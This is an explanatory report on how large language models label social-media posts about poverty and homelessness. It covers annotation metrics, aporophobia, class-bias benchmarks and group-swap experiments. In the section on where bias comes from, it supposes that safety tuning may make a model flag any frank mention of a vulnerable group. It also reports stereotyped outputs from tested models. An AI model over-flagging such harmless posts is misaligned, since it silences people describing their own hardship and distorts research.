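# Social bias in large language models that label posts about poverty, homelessness and other sensitive subjects

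## What it means for a language model to label posts, and how bias enters

LLM annotation is the use of a large language model (LLM) to assign category labels to texts, in place of people or alongside them. An LLM is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The same ability lets it choose a label for a post from a list of categories. Social scientists use LLM annotation to study collections of posts too large for anyone to read, and platforms and public bodies use it too. Many of the questions they ask the model are contested, such as whether a post is hateful, whether it stereotypes homeless people, or whether its writer opposes a shelter nearby.

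A model may mislabel posts about some groups more often than posts about others. The main example in this report is bias against poor people, which the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina named aporophobia.

People use the word "bias" for several different problems with such labels. It can mean prejudice in the post itself, as when the writer calls homeless people thieves. It can mean prejudice in the model, where the labels change with the group a post mentions even though nothing else has changed. It can also mean ordinary labelling errors that affect no group more than another. Suppose a model labels this invented post hostile: "My neighbours say everyone in that shelter steals, and they're wrong." The label is an error because the writer rejects the stereotype, but one post can't show whether the error also reflects prejudice in the model. Testing for that would mean comparing the label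 with the one the model gives the same sentence about a student residence, then repeating the comparison with many similar pairs.

### From codebook to count

Labelling starts with a codebook, which is a written list of categories, each with a definition, rules for what it includes and excludes, and examples. Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *OATH-Frames*, built one for American posts about homelessness on Twitter, now X. Four experts each read the same 100 posts, compared notes, and repeated this with new posts until they found no new themes. Of the nine categories they ended with, two matter most for the study of bias. *Harmful generalisation* covers blanket statements that attribute something undesirable to people experiencing homelessness, for example that they are violent or dirty. *NIMBY*, short for "not in my backyard", covers opposition to shelters, housing projects or the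 presence of homeless people in one's own area. A post can have several labels, and 54% of the posts the experts labelled had more than one.

Definitions this short leave many posts undecided, so the experts also wrote guidelines for hard cases. Saying that someone "looks homeless", meaning unkempt, counts as a harmful generalisation, but a story about one homeless person who did something harmful does not. A post that defends homeless people against a stereotype gets both the harmful generalisation label and a label for solutions and interventions. A raw count of harmful generalisations therefore includes posts written to refute them, so treating the count as a measure of hostility overstates the hostility even if every label is correct.

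The next step is to write the prompt, the instruction that the model receives. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend putting the task, the definitions and the required answer format in a fixed part, and the text to label in a part that changes each time. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples. Some researchers now have a model draft the codebook too. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a published article and asked it to specify when the answer should be Yes, when it should be No and which cases are borderline, then checked each component against the article.

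The model takes the prompt and the post, computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. With the randomness setting at zero, it returns the most likely continuation, which researchers usually restrict to the permitted labels. As Fang and colleagues point out, the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label. Small changes in wording can also change the result, and a company may update a hosted model without telling its users.

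Before trusting the model's labels, researchers score them against *reference labels*, which are human labels for a sample of the same posts. Many papers call these a gold standard, though they also contain mistakes. Fang and colleagues advise splitting the sample into three parts: one for improving the prompt, one for choosing among candidate prompts, and one reserved for the final score. Without the split, a prompt can look good only because its author tuned it to those particular posts. If the score is acceptable, the model labels the full collection and the researchers calculate, for example, what percentage of posts generalise about homeless people or oppose a shelter.

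In the homelessness study, experts took about 187 seconds to label a post on their own, and about 29 seconds when they checked suggestions from GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that period. At the slower pace, one person would need roughly 125,000 hours, or more than sixty working years, to label the full collection of 2.4 million posts. Ranjit and colleagues instead trained a smaller language model on the labelled posts and used it to label the rest. They also describe the reading as emotionally hard on the experts, which is another reason to give some of it to a model. For a small project, hand-labelling may still be cheaper, because writing and testing prompts takes time.

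Checking a model's labels is quicker than labelling from scratch, partly because reviewers only judge the labels the model suggests. Ranjit and colleagues warn that model annotators may reflect harmful biases, and they had experts remove labels that GPT-4 had wrongly added. The share of assigned labels that were correct rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of true labels found fell slightly. The experts did not add labels that GPT-4 had missed. This kind of review is therefore much better at correcting posts wrongly labelled hostile than at finding hostile posts the model overlooked.

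### Aporophobia

According to Pérez Zafrilla (2026), in *Aporofobia*, Cortina coined the word "aporophobia" in two newspaper articles, in 1995 and 2000, and set out the theory in a 2017 book. The *áporos* is the person without resources, who seems to have nothing interesting to offer in return. Cortina argues that people evolved to cooperate with those who can give something back and to put disturbing information out of mind, and that societies built on exchange exclude people who have nothing to exchange. Pérez Zafrilla concludes that everyone is prone to aporophobia, including poor people, and that a child from a wealthy family can be "poor" in the playground if popularity is what matters there. He objects to scholars who narrow the idea to dislike of the destitute.

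When labelling posts, though, coders can apply only the narrower idea. In *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor*, Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2025) use Cortina's phrase "rejection, aversion, fear and contempt for the poor" and look for these attitudes in tweets about people who lack money or housing. They separate *direct* aporophobia, where writers voice their own views, from *reporting*, where writers describe or criticise the views and conduct of others.

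Aporophobia matters for policy mainly because it involves blaming the poor for their poverty. Marquis, Kuhn and Tillmann (2025), in *Causal attributions of poverty*, asked people in Switzerland how far they agreed with four explanations of poverty: laziness, bad luck, social injustice, and the inevitable course of the modern world. They argue that governments find it easier to keep social protection minimal, or to justify cutting it, when the public blames the poor. Their data cover only who holds which view, so the claim about governments rests on earlier research. *Not all poor are equal* cites some of that research, which found that people who explain poverty by individual failings tend to favour restrictive welfare programmes. It also cites evidence that people apply such explanations more readily to "welfare recipients" than to "poor people", so the words a post uses for the group are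 informative.

An experiment in *Gendered Social Perceptions of "The Poor"* comes closer to showing cause and effect. Participants who thought about men in poverty held the individual more responsible than those who thought about women in poverty, and viewed social protection less favorably. The difference in blame helped explain the difference in attitudes. The link from attitudes to legislation rests more on argument than on measurement. Curto and colleagues reason that policymakers find it harder to approve and carry out help for people whom the public considers undeserving.

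Discrimination also harms poor people in ways that don't involve legislation. In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, De Schutter (2022), writing as the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, cites a French test in which researchers sent employers CVs with and without signs of poverty, such as the address of a temporary shelter. The net discrimination rate against applicants with those signs was 30%. He adds that fear of such treatment discourages people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

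### Measuring the errors

Most studies of LLM annotation report a few standard measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose two models label the same 100 posts that mention homeless people. According to the reference labels, 20 of the posts contain a harmful generalisation and 80 are harmless.

| Invented data: 100 posts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts labelled harmful | 12 | 18 |
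| Harmful posts labelled harmless | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmful | 6 | 19 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmless | 74 | 61 |
| Precision | 12/18 = 0.67 | 18/37 = 0.49 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| False benign rate | 8/20 = 40% | 2/20 = 10% |
| False alarm rate | 6/80 = 7.5% | 19/80 = 24% |
| Prevalence gap | 18 − 20 = −2 points | 37 − 20 = +17 points |
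| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.50 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's "harmful" labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of harmful posts that it finds. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here "harmful" and "harmless", so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Model A's F1 is 0.63 for "harmful" and 0.91 for "harmless", so its macro-F1 is 0.77.

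The *false benign rate* is the share of harmful posts that an annotator labels harmless. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless posts that an annotator labels harmful. The false alarm rate can be low even when most flagged posts are harmless. Model B flags only 24% of harmless posts, yet more than half of the posts it flags are harmless, because harmless posts are much more common than harmful ones.

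The *prevalence gap* is the percentage of posts to which a model gives a label minus the percentage that have it in the reference labels. Model A labels 18 of 100 posts as harmful, compared with 20 in the reference labels. Its gap is only −2 percentage points, even though it mislabels 14 posts, because its eight misses and six false alarms almost cancel out.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two annotators, human or machine, corrected for chance. Model A agrees with the reference labels on 86 posts. Two annotators who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on about 69. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (86 − 69.2) ÷ (100 − 69.2), or 0.55. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The human coders who labelled tweets for aporophobia agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.57. Their task was different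 because they had three categories, but their kappa gives a rough idea of how much careful people differ on this subject.

The two invented models have the same F1 but would do opposite kinds of damage. A real model's errors can be just as lopsided. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) used the open model Llama 3.3 to sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46. The model was usually right when it used the label, but it missed more than half of the reports that should have had it. The F1 of about 0.60 doesn't show which kind of error was more common.

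Overall rates also don't show whose posts are mislabeled. Suppose that 20 of the 80 harmless posts come from people describing their own homelessness, and that five of Model A's six false alarms are on those posts. The false alarm rate is then 25% for these writers and below 2% for everyone else, but the numbers in the table don't change. To see the difference, a researcher has to know who wrote the posts, or at least whom they are about, and compute the rates for each group separately.

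### Three harms

A high false benign rate means that many hostile posts about a group go unflagged, so platforms leave them up and researchers don't count them. Ranjit and colleagues ran their expert-labelled posts through Perspective, a service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and most of the posts with harmful generalisations scored below 0.5. Some of these low scores may be correct, since the experts gave the same label to posts that argue against a stereotype. But one low-scoring post likened being badly dressed at home to being a homeless drug addict. Its contempt is expressed as a joke about clothes, which contains little that Perspective would detect as toxic.

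False alarms silence harmless posts by or for the group. A system might flag a woman's post about sleeping in her car, or a charity's post that quotes an insult in order to answer it. In the tweets that Curto and colleagues labelled, 520 voiced aporophobic views directly and 723 reported or criticised them. They chose topics where such views were likely, so the proportions do not hold for the platform as a whole. But if a moderation system deleted everything in that sample to do with aporophobia, more than half of the deleted tweets would be ones that reported or criticised it, including sentences like "most poor people aren't violent". It is harder to find out how often models flag homeless people's own posts. Ranjit and colleagues reasonably removed first-person accounts of homelessness from their collection because they were studying what the public thinks, so their reference labels cannot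 be used to measure this error for the people it would hurt most.

The third harm is to public knowledge, when a study misreports what people think. The prevalence gap depends on the two error rates and on how common the label truly is. A council that reads of widespread opposition to shelters may drop a plan that most residents would have accepted, and an advocacy group may spend money answering a stereotype that few people voice. Biased labels can also distort comparisons between places. Ranjit and colleagues found more harmful generalisations in posts about states where a larger share of homeless people sleep outdoors. If a model over-labelled posts that mention tents and encampments, part of that pattern would come from the model. There is no sign that this happened, but the overall F1 would not rule it out.

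### Where bias could come from

A model's labels could disadvantage a group in at least five ways, all of which are hypotheses to test. The text on which a model learned may link homelessness with crime and drugs so often that the model treats the link as part of the meaning. Developers then train models further to avoid giving offence, which may make a model so cautious that it flags any frank mention of a vulnerable group. A model may also rely on surface words, applying the label whenever "homeless" appears next to "addict", regardless of who is speaking or what their point is. The label definitions may leave the group out. Anti-discrimination law has mostly protected people by sex, race, religion and similar traits, as De Schutter notes, and most aporophobic posts break no platform safety rule, according to Curto and colleagues. A model that applied such a rule exactly would not flag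 contempt for poor people. Finally, the human reference labels may be biased, so a model could score well by repeating the coders' prejudice.

Each of these routes should produce a different pattern of errors. If the bias comes from learned associations, the label should change when a researcher swaps the group and keeps the rest of the sentence. If the model is too cautious, it should wrongly flag sympathetic posts as well as neutral ones. If the definitions have a gap, careful human coders who follow the same rules should miss the same posts as the model. Biased reference labels are the hardest to detect, because researchers usually judge a model by how well it agrees with those labels. Tuning can make this worse. *CALICO* (2026), which presents a tool for writing and correcting annotation prompts, includes an analysis suggesting that prompts optimised against a coder's labels pick up that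 coder's own reading of the codebook.

Labels that consistently lean one way are therefore weak evidence of prejudice on their own. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model scored ten students' conversations about study goals for how specific the goals were. It disagreed with the experts on seven and scored all seven higher than they did. Its explanation for one of those scores treated being measurable and actionable as part of being specific. The higher scores came largely from this loose definition, and after the researchers revised the instructions, agreement with the experts rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on a scale similar to kappa.

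To sort out such cases, Tai and Li have a reviewer read the post, the written rule, the reference label and the model's label together. The model erred if the rule clearly supports the reference label, while the reference label is suspect if the rule clearly supports the model's. An ambiguous rule suggests a problem with the codebook, and some disputes need a new decision about what the category should mean. Tai and Li also rerun the model with meaningless codes in place of the category names, to see how much it relied on the names. For posts about homelessness, this would mean replacing the words "harmful generalisation" with a code and keeping the definition. If many labels then changed, the model had been responding to the name as well as to the rule.

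## Benchmark tests of what models say about class and poverty

A bias benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers put to many models and score in the same way. Most benchmarks deal with race and gender, and tests of how models treat poor people are newer and fewer. Benchmarks test for prejudice in the model itself and contain no real posts, so a good score does not show that a model labels posts about poor people fairly.

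### How the tests work

The simplest tests compare how probable a model finds two sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 examples, each pairing a more stereotyping sentence with a less stereotyping one. One example pairs the claim that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics with the same claim about people who live in mansions. A model favours the stereotype if it gives the trailer-park sentence the higher probability. All three models they tested favoured the stereotyping sentences in all nine categories. In sentence-completion tests, which use the same idea, researchers leave a blank and check whether the model fills it with, for example, "poor" or "wealthy".

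In a forced-choice test, researchers describe a situation and tell the model to pick one of two people who differ only in class. Nothing in the description justifies choosing either person, so any choice counts as bias. The model passes if it declines to choose or objects to the question.

Other tests leave out information needed to answer their questions. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which *BBQ* (2021) introduced. Of its 58,492 questions, 6,864 concern socioeconomic status and another 11,160 combine class with race, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024).

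Some of the socioeconomic questions compare someone from a low-income family with someone from a rich one. In an invented item with the same structure, Ana grew up in a low-income family, Ruth grew up in a rich one, and they rent flats in the same building. The model is asked "Who is behind on the rent?" and can answer "Ana", "Ruth" or "unknown". The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that Ruth has missed two payments while Ana has always paid on time, which makes "Ruth" the right answer. Both versions also come with the opposite question, "Who always pays on time?", so each item yields four questions. The opposite question helps distinguish a model that stereotypes Ana from one that names her whatever the question.

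Researchers report accuracy separately for the unclear and the clear versions, along with two bias scores that run from −100 to +100. For the clear versions, they take the share of answers other than "unknown" that match the stereotype, double it, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. For the unclear versions, they also multiply by the share of questions the model got wrong. If a model answers 100 unclear questions with 90 "unknowns", 8 stereotyped answers and 2 that contradict the stereotype, its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1 × 100 = 6. That is close to zero, even though four out of five of the model's guesses went against the poorer person.

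This makes sense for estimating how often users will see a stereotyped answer, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model would do if it had to choose every time.

Models from 2021 and 2022 often relied on stereotypes when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. When that information was supplied, they were somewhat more accurate if the right answer matched the stereotype. *BBQ* warns that a low bias score doesn't prove a model is unbiased. One reason is that a model picking names at random will match the stereotype about half the time and score near zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small models, calls this kind of empty fairness "vacuous neutrality" and reports F1 alongside the bias scores.

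### SocioEval

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from 2025 a forced-choice test of class bias. They wrote 40 question templates by hand, covering eight themes and 18 narrower topics. One template says that only one of two people can get a job dealing with clients, based on first impressions of their clothing, and asks who should get it. Its negative version asks who should be turned down. Each template has two blanks, which the researchers filled with all six pairings of four classes: working, middle, upper-middle and upper. This produced 240 prompts, and 3,120 responses across the 13 models.

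Two researchers read each response and sorted it into one of six categories. Three of these count as biased: repeating a stereotype, preferring one class, and treating class as a sign of competence or character. The other three count as unbiased: refusing, insisting on fair criteria, and describing society's prejudice while criticising it. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion but do not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to judge how clear the boundaries between categories were.

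| Models in SocioEval | Biased responses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.42% to 1.67% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 5.42% to 7.08% |
| Seven open models, including Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek | 5.42% to 20.83% |
| Mistral (Large, Small) | 27.92% to 33.75% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of biased responses, with one out of 240, and Mistral Small had the highest, with 81. Size did not explain the ranking, since Haiku is the smaller of the two Claude models tested.

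Bias also varied widely with the theme of the question. Models gave biased responses to 25.13% of the questions on lifestyle and living standards, 21.39% of those on urban and rural backgrounds, 14.36% of those on etiquette and taste, and 2.31% of those on education. Kumar and colleagues highlight the tenfold gap between lifestyle and education, but the rate was lowest for criminality, at 0.26%. If each theme had five of the 40 templates, that would be one biased response out of 390. This result looks reassuring because crime is central to many stereotypes about poor and homeless people. However, models that almost never name the likelier criminal when asked outright may still fail to object to a post that does, and the result is little evidence either way.

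Part of the ranking reflects willingness to refuse rather than prejudice. The prompts instruct the model to choose directly between two people, so a model can pass only by disobeying. The Claude models refused more than 80% of the time and the Mistral models less than 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave four biased responses, which is 1.67% of all its responses. But at that refusal rate, fewer than 48 of its responses were not refusals, so more than 8% of those were biased. The published rates are fair for judging how an assistant responds when someone asks it to hire by social class, because refusing is then the right behaviour. They are a poor guide to the associations the model would draw on if it couldn't refuse.

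The rates also do not show the direction of the bias. A model that always preferred the working-class candidate would count as biased every time, as would one that always preferred the upper-class candidate. The paper's examples of biased answers all favour the richer person, and that may well be the usual pattern.

The rates that Kumar and colleagues report conflict with their conclusion that bias is strongest between classes that are far apart. The highest rate, 18.92%, was for upper class against upper-middle class, which are adjacent. The rate was 10.58% for upper class against working class and 7.31% for working class against middle class. A better reading is that models choose between two people more readily when neither is poor, perhaps because the words "working class" make the question look more like a request to discriminate. If so, a good part of the measured class bias is a preference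 between two well-off groups, which has little to do with aporophobia.

They also write that models give biased answers without refusing when a prompt hints at class through a job or a neighbourhood. This is plausible and consistent with research on dialect prejudice, but every class label in their prompts is explicit, and they report no rate for indirect hints.

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers believe that models need outside testing. The results do not obviously serve that interest, since some models did almost perfectly. Carelessness is a bigger worry, because several entries in the reference list have placeholder numbers where identifiers should be, and one credits an earlier benchmark, SilverSpoon, to mostly the wrong people. These errors don't change the counts, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the test.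 A repeat could also include the newer models that have replaced many of the 13. When Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 frontier models write stories for StereoTales, every model produced harmful associations, so more recent models are unlikely to be free of the problem.

### Which people the models take to be poor

In 2022, before chatbots were common, Curto and colleagues, who later labelled tweets for aporophobia, looked for class bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure how close the words for poor people lie to unpleasant words. They found bias against the poor in embeddings built from news, Twitter and Wikipedia. The bias was stronger in the news embeddings for words about beliefs, and in the Twitter embeddings for words about behaviour.

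Evidence from the next generation of models was weaker. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) measured how strongly three models that predict missing words (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) linked different groups with offensive language. The link was stronger for disadvantaged social classes than for advantaged ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

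Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, tested which groups models associate with poverty. They started with 50 template sentences, such as one about how people in the property market see a certain group. They reworded these and changed the grammar to get 843 versions, then inserted terms for gender, race, religion and marital status to get 956,805 sentences, each with a blank. For each blank, they compared the probabilities that four models gave to nine words for being poor and nine for being rich.

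The main measure is the probability of the "poor" words divided by the probability of the "poor" and "rich" words together. If a model gives the "poor" words a total probability of 0.04 and the "rich" words 0.01, the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8. A ratio of 0.5 means the model favors neither set of words. Neutral phrases such as "these people" scored about 0.6 in three of the models, so it is more useful to compare other phrases with that level than with 0.5.

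| Poverty ratio | Falcon | Llama 2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral terms | 0.596 | 0.602 | 0.457 |
| "Woman" | 0.799 | 0.765 | close to neutral |
| "Man" | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.471 |
| Highest for race | 0.825 (Indigenous) | 0.861 (Latino) | 0.463 (Indigenous) |
| Lowest for race | 0.234 (White) | 0.270 (White) | 0.451 (Latino) |

Combining terms widened the gaps. In Falcon the ratio was 0.867 for a widowed Indigenous woman and 0.238 for a white man in a common-law marriage.

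BERT, the oldest of the four, barely distinguished between groups. This is not necessarily a sign of fairness, because BERT was also worse at choosing words that made sense in the sentence. Arzaghi and colleagues suggest that it may have been unable to pick up the associations. Such a model would be a poor choice for labelling posts, because it has to recognise a stereotype to flag it.

These ratios don't measure hostility to poor people, since a model that predicts a widow has less money than a married man may have learned something about incomes. They matter for labelling when the label depends on whether the person in a post is poor. If a post mocks "that woman outside the station", a model that infers from her sex or race that she is poor could label it an attack on the poor, but label the same joke about a man as ordinary rudeness.

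Researchers can test chatbots more directly by asking them to invent a person. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 write 200-word descriptions of people and then state each person's class as lower, middle or upper. The prompts gave either the person's race or only a name common in one racial group. Each model wrote 50 descriptions per racial group for each type of prompt.

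When the prompt gave only names, GPT-4o mini assigned lower-class status to 50% of people with Black names, 46% of those with Hispanic names, 44% of those with White names and 28% of those with Asian names. When the prompt stated the person's race, the share fell to 14% for Black people and 0% for White and Asian people, but only to 38% for Hispanic people. A test that only used explicit race labels would have missed most of what the model did with names.

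The pattern did not hold across models. Cohere's Command R+ described 90% of people as upper-class when the prompt said they were White. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 42% of people when the prompt said they were Black. However, it refused every prompt about White people and half of those about Black people, so its percentages for race cover only the prompts it answered.

With only 50 descriptions, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 63%, so the gap between Black and White names in GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues took the White names from New York birth records, choosing the names most specific to each group, and all four models described between 72% and 82% of the people with those names as Jewish. The results for White names may therefore reflect what the models associate with Jewish people in New York City.

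### Who is in the wrong

Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024), in *Born With a Silver Spoon?*, came closer to measuring attitudes towards the poor. Their dataset, SilverSpoon, has three parts. The most relevant is a set of 3,000 short dilemmas in which a poor person does something harsh or illegal, such as stealing from a shop or breaking into a shelter in winter. The model has to decide whether the poor person or the other party is in the wrong. GPT-4 wrote the first 1,000 dilemmas, and software produced the rest by swapping in synonyms.

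The researchers collected answers from three annotators who grew up in well-off families and earned more than $200,000 a year, and from three who grew up in poor families and earned less than $40,000. Agreement was high within each group (a kappa of 0.781 among the richer annotators and 0.793 among the poorer ones) but barely above chance between the groups (0.141).

The richer annotators were more lenient toward the poor person, deciding against the other party in 46.67% of their labels, compared with 36.30% for the poorer annotators. This fits Pérez Zafrilla's view that poor people are also prone to aporophobia, but it could also be that someone who has been poor and never stole judges theft more strictly. Three people per group also can't represent a social class. Still, a model's score would depend on which group supplied the reference labels.

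The models differed from one another even more than the people did. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in 157 of the 3,000 dilemmas, or about 5%. Yi-6B, a small model trained on English and Chinese, did so in 1,883, or about 63%. Many of Yi-6B's answers were incoherent, so its result is weak evidence that it favors poor people.

Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the models cannot show empathy for poor people. The design does not support that conclusion, because none of the dilemmas is repeated with a rich person in the same role. A model that rejects stealing in every case would get the same result as one biased against the poor, and GPT-4's explanations relied heavily on the law. GPT-4 also sorted the other models' answers into those that favoured the poor person and those that did not, which adds a possible source of error.

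The OpenAI model agreed with the poorer annotators on 64.7% of the dilemmas, the best result of any model. But those annotators blamed the poor person 63.7% of the time, so always blaming the poor person would have scored almost as well. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.056.

Another part of SilverSpoon repeats the test of names with cities and jobs. On average, the models gave well-paid jobs to men with White names in rich cities 88.5% of the time, and to men with Black names in the same cities 38.7% of the time. In poor cities, the figure fell to 60.3% for White names but rose slightly to 41.3% for Black names. Men with Indian names had the largest increase from poor cities to rich ones, from 57.6% to 90.2%, while the figure for men with Hispanic names barely changed, from 46.4% to 47.7%.

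### From benchmark scores to labels

SocioEval, SilverSpoon and the tests by Arzaghi and Wang and their colleagues don't show whether what a model says about class and poverty predicts how it will label posts, because none of them had models classify posts for hostility towards the poor. An older study, *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models* (Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan, 2023), provides the closest evidence. It tested both what models said about groups and how related classifiers labelled sentences about them.

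The study's list of 93 stigmatised groups came from psychology and includes people who are homeless, people who are working class or poor, and people who live in trailer parks or public housing. The study compared these with 29 conditions that carry no stigma. The test sentences came from the Social Distance Scale, a questionnaire about how close people are willing to get to members of a group. A typical sentence describes renting a room to someone with a certain condition and leaves a blank for how the speaker feels about it. Six models filled in the blanks, and people judged which of the words were negative. Negative words were on average 20 percent more probable when the sentence mentioned a stigmatised group.

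The researchers then gave plain sentences about the same groups to four sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative. These were the same kinds of models with extra training for the task. Bias in the blanks correlated strongly with bias in the labels, at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. One sentence said only that some people had less than a high school education, and all four classifiers labelled it negative.

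This is evidence that prejudice in a model can affect its labels, but it has limits for labelling posts about poverty. The sentences had no context, and a "negative" label for a sentence about homelessness could mean that homelessness is a bad thing to go through. Mei and colleagues' summary highlights disease, disability, education and mental illness as the areas where the classifiers leaned negative, and doesn't list poverty. The classifiers also learned their task from labelled examples. An LLM that follows a written codebook is given a definition, which might or might not weaken the link between prejudice and labels.

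A later study from the same research group suggests that labelling can fail even when answers are clearly biased. In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) tested three small open models from IBM, Meta and Mistral on 10,360 yes-or-no questions about the same 93 groups. In one question, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who belongs to one of the groups. The models gave the biased answer in 60% of cases for groups that people see as threatening, such as gang members, and in 11% for groups defined by traits such as age or ethnicity. As in SocioEval, an unclear answer counted as unbiased. The models also rated the groups as more dangerous, on average, than people did.

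Each of these models has a companion guardrail, a separate model that labels incoming requests as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran the same questions through the guardrails and counted a biased answer as prevented if the guardrail had flagged the question. By this measure, IBM's guardrail reduced biased answers by 10.4%, Meta's by 1.4% and Mistral's by 7.8%. The guardrails often failed to recognise that a question invited discrimination, or flagged it for some other reason. Some of these misses may come from the categories rather than from prejudice, since it is debatable whether a doctor's question about refusing a patient belongs under "hate".

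Refusal is the main reason to expect only a weak link between benchmark scores and labelling in current models. A model that declines to choose between a working-class and an upper-class candidate must still label a post about people on benefits. If it refuses because its training made it too cautious, it may also flag harmless posts about poverty. If its refusals only hide ordinary stereotypes, it may fail to flag contempt for the poor. The model could get a near-perfect score on SocioEval in either case.

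A bad score is just as hard to interpret. When instructed to choose between social classes, Mistral Small did so more often than any other model in SocioEval. Annotators also have to follow instructions, so a model that does this might apply a codebook faithfully too. Having learned the stereotypes can also help, because a model needs them to recognize that a joke about trailer parks is an insult.

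A researcher choosing a model for labelling would learn more from its score on the clear versions of BBQ's socioeconomic questions than from an overall score that mixes in the "unknown" answers. In the clear versions, the text contains the answer, and the test is whether the model sticks to it when a stereotype points the other way. Labelling requires much the same thing. A model that reads that Ruth missed her payments and still answers "Ana" is likely to misread posts in which a homeless person is the victim of a theft.

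Researchers can also prevent an open model from refusing by giving it a SocioEval question and comparing only the probabilities of the two class names. The model then has to choose one, as an annotator has to pick a label. To test whether these choices predict labelling errors, researchers would have the same models label the same set of posts about poverty and compare their error rates with the benchmark results. Thirteen models would be barely enough, because with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 before it is statistically distinguishable from zero. A moderate link between benchmark and labels could easily go unnoticed.

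## Controlled experiments that change only the group or the dialect

The most direct way to test a model's labels for prejudice is to give it two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 hostile sentences about Muslims, then the same 200 with "poor people" in place of "Muslims". If the model labels 150 of the first set hateful (75%) and 110 of the second (55%), the change of group caused the 20-point gap, because nothing else differed. Other experiments keep the meaning fixed and change the dialect.

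Unlike most of the benchmarks, these experiments have the model label text as an annotator would. They need no reference labels, so prejudiced human coders can't hide the effect. But when the two labels differ, the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong or why the model treated the groups differently. Some sentences also change meaning when the group changes. For example, "They should get a job" is a familiar taunt about homeless people but makes little sense about pensioners.

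### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built each hostile sentence from four parts: the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase (for example, that the group are criminals or a drain on the system), and one of 70 endings or none. Of the endings, 25 were mild, 25 urged serious harm such as extermination, and 20 called for a specific act such as burning down a building. The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but its count of 958,500 hostile sentences implies 54. Positive and neutral sentences, included for comparison, brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

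Seven systems scored the sentences. Four were general-purpose models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the toxicity scorer Perspective. The general-purpose models received a short zero-shot prompt to rate the text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it. Fasching and Lelkes report all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

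| Category | Groups | Mean hate score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 20 | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 9 | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 13 | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disabilities | 13 | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Migration | 6 | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Age | 5 | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Class | 10 | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 9 | 0.557 | 0.311 |
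| Ideology | 17 | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Interest group | 12 | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Hostile sentences about class groups scored 0.21 lower than those about race and 0.25 lower than those about sexual orientation. Scores for class were also more spread out, as measured by the standard deviation. Fasching and Lelkes treat this as a sign that the systems disagree more about class. They may be right, but the standard deviation seems to pool sentences and groups as well as systems, so very dissimilar groups within a category would also produce a large spread.

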